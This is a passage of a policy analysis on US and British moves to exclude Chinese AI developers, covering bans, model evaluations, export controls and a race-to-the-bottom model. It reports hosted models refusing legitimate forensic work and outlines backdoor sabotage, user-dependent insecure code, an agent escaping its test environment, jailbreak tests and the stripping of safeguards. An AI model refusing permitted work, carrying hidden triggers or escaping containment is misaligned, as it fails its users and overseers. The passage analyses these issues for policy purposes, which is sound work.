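Hugging Face investigated the attack afterwards with a Chinese open-weight model run on its own systems, because hosted models had blocked the forensic work. Their safeguards presumably couldn't distinguish that work from an attack.

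### The order against DeepSeek

The US government's order against DeepSeek covers only a small part of the table. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026 and that his department made it public on 19 October, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. The order rests on a 2018 law that lets the government keep risky suppliers out of its information technology.

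The order bars civilian agencies from buying from DeepSeek or its affiliates and requires them to keep the company's products off their approved lists and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Unlike the purchase ban, this requirement extends to third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the notice quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. Agencies would have to remove a help-desk program that a Texan software firm built on DeepSeek's weights, even if it didn't carry the DeepSeek name.

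The notice mentions third-party products only in the part about removal so, read literally, it would let an agency buy the Texan program and then require the agency to delete it. Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026) reports that the purchase ban also covers such products, which is surely the intention.

Agencies had 60 days from the signing to request exceptions, for instance because a product supports a critical function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which is separate from CAISI) decides whether to grant them, according to ExecutiveGov. The order doesn't apply to national security systems, which have their own orders.

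Under the regulation in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the only private firms that may have to remove anything are contractors and subcontractors covered by the order. A bank or power company with no federal contract isn't affected.

The order reduces only the danger from DeepSeek's agents inside civilian agencies. It doesn't stop an agency from replacing DeepSeek with Moonshot's Kimi the next day.

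Most of Mullin's reasons concern data that flows to servers in China. That problem disappears when an agency runs the weights on its own machines. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, whoever made the model. She is right about data, but a model on an American server can still follow a hijacker's instructions or write bad code. Mullin also warned that the models may contain malware or other weaknesses, which would justify removing third-party products as well. But his evidence for this was weak because it concerned flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

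### Chinese models in American companies

The two House committees want to go much further. On 20 November 2026 their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They looked closely at Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

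The committees found that American companies already use these models widely, mainly because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a small chunk of text). The committees also found that the United States has no open-weight alternative of comparable price and quality, and that much of the Chinese progress relies on capabilities taken from American models. They found that Beijing spreads open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent. They judged that the risks are growing and that ordinary tests may miss some of them.

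The three companies' answers show how much they rely on Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, where they help with about 80,000 of its exchanges with guests and hosts each day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. It said that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months, but that most of the others would be easier to replace. Anysphere had built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

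Nobody knows how much American companies use Chinese models in total. Uren reports that 60% of American tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models in August 2026, and that most of those models were Chinese. CNBC figures quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times put the Chinese share of American companies' use at 30% to 46% in the weeks since February. These shares could be too high for the economy as a whole, because OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most companies do. But they leave out every company that runs the weights on its own servers, and the committees warn that they could drastically understate the true use.

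A company may not know that it uses a Chinese model. The committees compare these models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to replace, and argue that models are harder to find because people can adapt and rename them. That has already happened in Japan. Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped to fund, was the country's largest model when it came out in March 2026. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

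The committees' case is weakest on harm. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, points out that they did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a data leak at any of the three companies. Uren calls the committees "a bit handwavy" about specific risks, and adds that any AI system might have hidden flaws. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all its models' output as untrusted. But Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), expects other companies and utilities to ignore security to get a lower price.

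The chairmen's twelve recommendations, in brief, would have the government:

- bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, take them out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them;
- launch a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities, lawful access to frontier models for training, and federal agencies as customers;
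- set a standard for recording a model's origins, and create an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models and components inside a product;
- test foreign models systematically, and share information about AI-related threats faster;
- let CISA coordinate reports of AI-related cyber incidents, and set up an independent board to investigate the serious ones;
- punish unauthorised distillation, and look into American firms that sell training data to Chinese developers;
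- agree common standards with allies, without regulating American developers too heavily.

None of this is law. The Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the two chairmen will lose their posts. But a wider government ban has support in both parties. In October, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and a Republican colleague introduced a bill that would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

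### The dispute over Kimi K3

The debate over banning Chinese open models outright, rather than only in government, peaked in July 2026. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored close to the best closed American models on a widely used index. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that the government was actively considering restricting American firms' access to Chinese open models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the head of the White House science office said on 22 July that Moonshot may have run a covert platform to distill American models and trained on advanced systems it had no permission to obtain.

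Officials had several options short of a ban. The day before K3 came out, Albergotti (2026) explained in *Washington confronts China’s open-source models* that they could declare the models a supply-chain risk, which would limit their use by companies that do business with the government. Officials also considered sanctions and trade restrictions against developers accused of improper distillation. Senator Tom Cotton proposed barring government agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.

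American industry replied with two letters. The startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed the first, dated 22 July. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who answered used open-weight models in their products, and said a ban would raise startups' costs while foreign competitors kept their access. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and others backed the second letter two days later. They defended open-weight models in general, arguing that openness supports competition and may be one of the most important paths to safety.

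Anthropic did not sign the second letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that the company opposed a blanket ban. He wanted targeted controls based on a model's capability and potential for misuse, so that less dangerous open models would stay available and any system capable of serious harm would face stronger testing. He also called for tighter chip controls and action against industrial-scale distillation.

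All of them have money at stake, though that doesn't make any of them wrong. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and startups save money by using those models. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Kimi, and it would gain from the chip controls and the action on distillation. Amodei's position would treat equally dangerous Chinese and American open models the same way, whereas a ban on Chinese models wouldn't cover American ones. Its weakness is that an American testing rule can't by itself stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China.

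No general ban had passed by 28 July, and the House committees did not call for one in November. One obstacle is that a ban could violate the constitutional protection of speech because the weights are freely available online, Kyle Chan of Brookings argues in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. He and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) consider it more workable to set procurement rules and publish findings about the models' security.

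A ban would also need to define a Chinese model. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, wrote the Atlantic Council's case against a ban. He asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a version hosted in Europe. Rakuten's model raises the same problem.

### Does a ban help if the weights stay online?

The central objection to a national ban is that it doesn't take the weights away from anyone who means harm. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues in general terms that restricting one model does not contain a capability. Ma Jihua, an analyst quoted in Global Times, says much the same about the DeepSeek order.

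A sales ban does very little to prevent misuse by outsiders. The companies that obey it, such as Airbnb, were not the ones likely to misuse a model. Someone planning to attack a power grid has already decided to break more serious laws, and may live in a country without a ban. The models' safeguards don't help much either. According to the House committees, removing them from a recent Z.ai model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power.

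A ban could even make defenders slightly worse off. Hugging Face's investigators would have lost the model they used after hosted models refused to help, while the attackers would have kept theirs.

The objection goes a little too far, because someone who has the weights may still be unable to run them. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. Few lone criminals own that many chips, so many would have to rent them or use a company that hosts the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can offer open models to customers, and Amazon and Microsoft could both do so. A ban on hosting would close the most convenient American services but leave foreign hosts, rented chips and smaller models, so it would mostly hinder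 impatient amateurs and have little effect on governments or organised criminal groups.

Supporters of restrictions reply that bans were always meant to do more than stop attackers. A ban could also reduce dependence on China, the risk of sabotage, and Chinese developers' revenue. The strength of the evidence varies a lot from one claim to the next.

CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese systems gives the Communist Party leverage over other countries, even if Beijing does nothing. This is partly right, because Beijing could withhold the next generation of models, but it can't switch off weights that a company has already downloaded. If relations broke down, DoorDash would be left with an ageing model and could spend six months replacing it, which would be expensive but far from catastrophic. Dependence on a service hosted in China is more dangerous, because someone there could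 cut it off during a crisis.

Sabotage is the best reason for a ban. Cotton worries that developers could hide a backdoor in the weights, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only in response to some trigger, and that audits give little assurance against it. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, points out that Chinese law obliges the country's developers to assist its intelligence services. The closest thing to evidence of sabotage is a finding, relayed by the Manhattan Institute, that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is. That is troubling, but it falls well short of a proven backdoor and might be an accident of training. Still, the lack of a proven case isn't very reassuring, because tests would miss a well-hidden backdoor.

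The danger also grows with the number of places that run the same weights. If fifty power companies used one model to manage their equipment, a single trigger could affect all fifty at once. A ban removes this risk for everyone who complies, even though attackers elsewhere still have the weights.

The claim about revenue is much weaker. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so forcing them to stop using Chinese models would cost Alibaba no direct income. This may change, because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A ban already costs Chinese developers income from customers who pay for their hosted services, but nobody seems to have published how much of their income comes from the United States.

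The case for a ban is therefore strongest where sabotage could cause mass harm, which is much less than the whole American market. A hidden flaw in a power grid's control system could kill people, whereas the same flaw in DoorDash's software might delay many deliveries. The committees' proposal to remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure would bring most of the safety benefit of a general ban. Startups could still use the cheap models, and a company attacked as Hugging Face was could still investigate with any model that doesn't refuse the task.

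## What outsiders can still learn about an excluded developer

A government that bans a developer's products still needs to know what that developer can build, because attackers in other countries may use its systems. Visibility means what outsiders can find out about a developer's capabilities, plans, safety practice and accidents. Effect (d) includes both visibility and whether anyone can act on a warning in time.

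A government laboratory can still download and test DeepSeek's weights even if DeepSeek's products are banned. But an agency that has deleted its DeepSeek agents can no longer catch them behaving strangely. The table lists the main ways outsiders learn about a developer and whether each is likely to remain available after exclusion.

| Source of information | What outsiders can learn | After a sales ban | After a ban on chips or rivals' models |
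|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Capability, built-in safeguards, a few traces of how training began | Survives | Survives while the developer keeps publishing |
| The public service | Capability and safeguards as customers meet them | Survives, but is harder to reach from the banning country | Survives, though a developer short of chips may ration it |
| The developer's own reports | Whatever it chooses to disclose, possibly including accidents | Survives, with less commercial reason to reassure foreigners | Survives, with more reason to hide which chips it used |
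| Testing before release, with the developer's help | Unreleased models, and capability with outer safeguards switched off | Probably lost in the banning country | Allowed, but the developer has less reason to agree |
| Customers' incident reports | Failures in everyday use | Lost where customers comply | Survives |
| Staff and research contacts | Unreleased models, internal use, accidents in training | Weakens over time | Weakens over time |
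| Suppliers' records | How much computing power the developer uses, and attempts at distillation | Survives | Lost at the suppliers that obey the ban |
| Intelligence | Possibly anything, but outsiders can rarely check it | Survives | Survives, with fewer friendly suppliers to ask |

Suppliers are an easily overlooked source of information about an excluded developer. A data-centre operator that rents chips to Moonshot knows roughly how many Moonshot uses and for how long. Anthropic was able to count the exchanges it suspected were used for distillation. A fully effective ban would end both kinds of record. A licensing system keeps more of them, since an operator applying for a licence presumably has to tell the Commerce Department who its customer is and how much computing power the customer wants.

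Developers' own reports can become more informative about the chips they train on. China Telecom disclosed in a technical paper that it pretrained its open-weight model Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). A company in China can boast about training on domestic chips but has good reason to keep quiet about using restricted American ones, so voluntary disclosures will tend to make Chinese developers look more self-sufficient than they are.

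Staff are among the few people who can describe a model before its release. Much of what the public knows about the delays to Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5 comes from people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. A sales ban still allows such conversations, but engineers at a company with no foreign customers or suppliers have fewer chances to talk to foreigners.

### Testing GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's help

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, without ever querying Z.ai's service. It checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks. CAISI's assessment is dated 8 July.

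The finding that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the best American models comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI used 15 benchmarks to estimate the abilities of 35 models, on a scale where a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The method is simple and predicts results well, but it reduces each model to one number, which can hide differences between skills. CAISI made a separate estimate for cyber tasks.

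The test was especially useful for cyber capability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, on which Z.ai had published no results of its own. Z.ai did report on coding, and placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard public benchmarks. CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test. Both findings could be right because the tests were different, but a buyer who had read only Z.ai's account would have expected too much.

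To test cyber safeguards, CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests and tried them on each model with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Even with the jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. It also resisted all 31 public methods of hijacking an agent. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

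The biology results were worse. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The test scored whether a model complied and how much it wrote, but not whether its answers were correct, so a detailed but useless reply would have counted against the model.

CAISI states several other limits. GLM-5.2 might give different results on Z.ai's own service, particularly on safeguards. The American models ran with their outer filters on for the safeguard tests, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, because someone who downloads it gets none. The tests therefore compare the products as a user would find them, and don't show whether Z.ai trained its model to refuse less or merely left out the filters. They also understate how easily a determined person could misuse GLM-5.2, because they covered prompting but not changes to the weights.

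### The British and American test of Kimi K3

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the model between those dates and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They presumably used Moonshot's hosted service, and they explain that they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

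One of these was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

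Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate. At the 95% confidence level, one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. The average of 17 steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind.

The other test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading American models reached the most serious outcome, running any code on the target, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. GLM-5.2 had scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier, so gaps of a few points shouldn't count for much, but the gap to the leading American models is far bigger.

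UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They caution that their simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built-in attack route. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models. The American models ran with their outer safeguards disabled, so their results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

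The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse on hacking than on general tests. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. That fits the results, but they could also mean that the company put little effort into training Kimi K3 to hack.

This kind of testing is good at measuring danger but gives defenders little or no warning. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned, according to *如何炼成全球参数最大开源模型* (2026) in the Communist Party newspaper 人民日报海外版, and neither government had an obvious way to stop it. Defenders got four days' notice that anyone would soon be able to download a model that sometimes breaks into weak networks. That was enough time to read the assessment and perhaps fix something urgent. For GLM-5.2 they got no notice, because the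 assessment came out about three weeks after the weights.

### What published weights leave out

Outsiders can sometimes learn more from a model's weights than its developer meant to reveal. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published an analysis of which chips Chinese developers had used. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) describes his method. A developer starts training by filling the model with pseudorandom numbers, which a program generates from a seed value. The arrangement of those numbers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Training leaves a few of them almost unchanged, so anyone with the finished weights can try different seeds and chips until the generated numbers match the ones that remain.

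DePue tried about six trillion combinations. For one of DeepSeek's V4 models, an Nvidia B300 chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers he checked, 445 of them exactly. An H100 could not reproduce them. He found traces of Blackwell, Nvidia's restricted generation of chips, in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. The traces in Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 systems, which gives some support to White House science adviser Michael Kratsios's claim in July that Moonshot had access to GB300s.

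The method identifies only the hardware that produced the starting numbers. A developer could have generated them on one system and trained on another, and nothing in the weights shows where the chips were or who owned them. Moonshot could have rented the chips abroad, so the traces don't prove smuggling or a breach of export controls. By mid-November no outside group had fully repeated DePue's experiments on physical chips. The technique may also soon stop working, because a developer that knows about it can overwrite the leftover numbers before publishing the weights.

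Even a perfect examination of the weights would cover only models the developer has chosen to release. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that open-weight developers still keep their training data and training code private. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company is using a stronger model internally, what it lets that model do, or how often something has nearly gone wrong.

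This matters more for loss of control than for misuse. CAISI could measure how well GLM-5.2 helps a hacker because hackers use the same weights. But no test of OpenAI's released products would have revealed the experimental model that reached Hugging Face in July. The public learned of the attack because an outside victim could report it. If an agent at Moonshot escaped its test environment and damaged only Moonshot's own computers, outsiders would probably never hear of it unless the company or an employee disclosed it. Washington and Beijing have been discussing a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, but a near miss inside one company might not qualify.

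Outsiders who rely on open weights therefore know least about the models that have had the least testing. A government that judges Moonshot by Kimi K3 may be assessing work that is already months old.

### China's draft controls on model weights

All of this depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish, and the Chinese government may soon have more say in that. On 16 October 2026, the Commerce and Science ministries proposed, in Announcement No. 48, 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI.

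The entry for the largest models would require a licence to export their architecture as well as their weights and source code. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises the thresholds. A model is covered if it meets any one of them:

- its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
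- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

By 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have crossed the first threshold. The largest training runs had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, ChinaTalk reports, citing Epoch AI. That is a fifth of the limit, so a developer whose training runs grow fivefold a year would reach it in about a year. Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 already had more than 2 trillion parameters. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times, so most flagships could soon cross the parameter threshold. The ranking test is the vaguest, because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. A top-ten place for usage, safety or training efficiency might be enough.

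How strict the controls would be depends on how a model leaves China. The Commerce Ministry set this out in a series of answers, which appear in full in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026):

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The weights are already public | No control |
| The developer publishes new weights as open source | Automatic licence, granted more or less on filing |
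| Foreigners use the model through an app, website or API | No control |
| The developer installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| The developer installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |

These rules make it easier to give the weights to everyone than to one foreign customer. That is a strange way to prevent misuse, one of the ministry's stated reasons for the rules. They make more sense as industrial policy, and ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. The draft is also less strict than it might have been. Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026) cites a July Financial Times report that regulators had talked to Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreigners' downloads of their weights.

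The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December. But one part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and licensing a model's weights to a foreign user counts as such an export, according to JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). JT&N, a Chinese law firm, also warns companies not to rely on the automatic licences until the final rules appear.

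It isn't settled whether a developer must register before publishing weights for free. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which, according to ChinaTalk, may refer to open-source releases. If so, the Chinese government would learn about new open models before anyone abroad does, and would know more about its developers whether or not foreigners did.

### Does exclusion make developers stop publishing?

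Critics of exclusion sometimes argue that it leads developers to stop releasing their model weights openly. They reason that a Chinese company gives its weights away to win foreign users and a reputation abroad, so if foreign governments ban its models, it gets less in return and might as well keep the weights secret.

Exclusion can also encourage a developer to publish its model's weights, because a company that can't sell its hosted service in the United States loses no American sales by doing so. A shortage of chips has a similar effect, because a developer that can't serve all its users can let other companies host the model for them. Moonshot limited subscriptions, for example, but anyone with enough chips could still run Kimi K3's published weights.

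So far, the behavior of excluded companies doesn't support the critics. Z.ai was already on the Entity List when it published GLM-5.2. The United States put the speech-recognition company iFlytek on the same list in 2019. Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026) reports that iFlytek released an open-source model on 22 October 2026, six days after Beijing announced its draft controls. That model has 293 billion parameters, far below the 2 trillion threshold, so its release is weak evidence of how developers will respond to the controls. Moonshot published Kimi K3 while American officials were openly discussing restrictions on Chinese models.

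These companies might have published even more without exclusion. But the simplest explanation for why developers keep models closed is that they earn more that way. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed without a foreign ban pushing them to, and ChinaTalk notes that openness has cost Chinese developers revenue. If Z.ai closes its next flagship model, pressure from its new shareholders will be at least as likely a cause as the Entity List.

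More plausibly, exclusion could lead Beijing to restrict open-source release. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added content-recommendation technology to the same export catalogue. A Chinese trade expert advised ByteDance to consider halting the sale talks, according to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020). An analyst quoted by KSL also sees the 2026 draft as a response to Western restrictions, though the ministry says it is routine and aimed at no country. So far Beijing has protected open-source release. But the ministry also promises to adjust the catalogue over time, and withdrawing an automatic licence is easier than restricting something that never needed a licence.

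If Chinese flagship models became closed, foreign testers could still use the hosted service, as they apparently did with Kimi K3. But the developer could block their accounts or change the model between tests, and they couldn't search the weights for backdoors or traces of the chips used. They could also test the model only with its filters on, because switching them off takes the developer's cooperation. American developers have given CAISI that kind of access, but a company that America has banned has little reason to offer it.

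### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Britain once obtained far more than public information from Huawei, a Chinese company it distrusted. Huawei wanted to sell equipment to British telephone networks, and inspection was in effect a condition of doing so, because the government wanted to know whether the equipment was safe. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and examined the company's source code.

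The arrangement's obvious weakness was that Huawei's employees were inspecting Huawei's products. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013. The government responded by creating an oversight board led by a senior official from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The board commissioned yearly audits of the centre's independence.

For its first few years the board reported that the centre had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In 2018 it said it could give only "limited assurance", partly because the centre could not reliably show that the source code it inspected was the code running in British networks. In 2019 the board reported no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. In one product the inspectors had found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, including some with publicly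 known flaws. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises on digital security, blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

Outsiders could hardly have learned this from finished equipment alone. Through inspection, Britain learned an unusual amount about Huawei but gained less control over it, and the faults it found were not fixed quickly. The board's 2020 report described continuing bad coding practice and a critical vulnerability that required extraordinary measures from British operators.

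American sanctions then made what the inspectors had learned less useful. In January 2020 Britain had decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of its 5G networks and limit it to 35% of the rest. In May the United States required chipmakers anywhere to get a licence before using American technology to make Huawei's chips. The National Cyber Security Centre judged that it could no longer count on managing the risk, because Huawei would have to redesign products around different components. On 14 July the responsible minister, Oliver Dowden, told Parliament that Britain could not be confident of guaranteeing the security of future Huawei 5G equipment affected by the sanctions. The government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

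American sanctions on Huawei's inputs had thus helped to end Britain's system of conditional access. They may only have hastened the decision, since American diplomats were already pressing London to exclude Huawei and the centre's own findings had made the company hard to defend. But the stated reason for the July decision was that the supply chain had changed.

AI models are less exposed to this problem. Moonshot may have to train Kimi K4 on Huawei chips, but if it publishes the weights, CAISI can still test them on Nvidia hardware as before. The difficulty of matching source code to the running product has a closer parallel in AI. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because that seemed to be the version Z.ai served to its users, but it could not be certain.

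An AI version of the Banbury centre would also have to inspect different things. Nobody can read a model's weights line by line as the British inspectors read Huawei's code, so the centre's staff would need to test models before release and see records of training runs and accidents. Huawei showed Britain code for products it was already selling there, but a developer would reveal much more by letting a foreign government examine a model its competitors didn't yet know about.

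## How exclusion changes the race between developers

A developer that wants to finish ahead of its rivals can save time by testing its systems less. The temptation depends partly on how close the rivals are, so shutting one developer out may change how careful the others are. This is effect (e). Supporters of chip controls often expect exclusion to lower the risk, since an American developer with a long lead over DeepSeek could slow down and still finish first. Critics expect it to make the race more hostile and everyone more reckless. A simple model from 2013 helps to work out when each side would be right.

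### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model needs four quantities:

- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI.
- Safety, s, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.
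- The lead, D, is the difference in capability between the best team and the next best.
- Enmity, e, is how bad a team finds a rival's victory. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Precautions subtract directly from capability, so the lead and safety are measured in the same unit. If full precautions would delay a developer by ten months, a three-month lead corresponds to D = 0.3, and a trailing team can close that lead by skipping three tenths of its precautions.

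Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to it, because its AI works with roughly that probability. If it loses instead, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the trailing team. It therefore wants to undercut the leader whenever

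s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

A leader that keeps its safety above D/e will lose the race, so it comes down to

s = D/e,

where the trailing team would do no better by winning than by losing. If D is at least as large as e, the leader can take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − D/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. The trailing team could still win by cutting its safety to 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because winning that way and losing are both worth 0.3 to it (losing is worth half of the leader's 0.6).

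Enmity in the derivation is how much the trailing team minds losing. The leader's feelings about its rival don't affect the result. If an American developer leads and a Chinese one trails, a chip ban could therefore do harm by making the Chinese developer more desperate, even if the American developer's attitude stays the same.

### What a ban does to the lead and to enmity

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised this model and recovered its formula as a special case. They also found that the trailing team's safety level in that case is 1 − e times the leader's. The table applies both results to a ban on the trailing team.

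| | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Trailing team's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 |
| Ban lengthens the lead, enmity stays the same | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Ban lengthens the lead, enmity rises | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1 |
| Ban doubles the lead, enmity rises | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.15 |

A ban helps only if the lead grows by a larger factor than enmity. In the third row, the lead grows by about 33% and enmity by 60%, so the ban makes a disaster more likely. With a lead of 0.4, enmity would have to stay below about 0.67 for the ban to help.

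In the last row, the leader becomes more careful and the excluded team less so. The excluded team's reduced care makes no difference in the 2013 model, where the loser never runs its AI, but real losers do run their systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made total safety depend partly on the loser's precautions, the danger rose as the loser's share grew. One reason is that each team's precautions then slow only that team, while both teams share the benefit.

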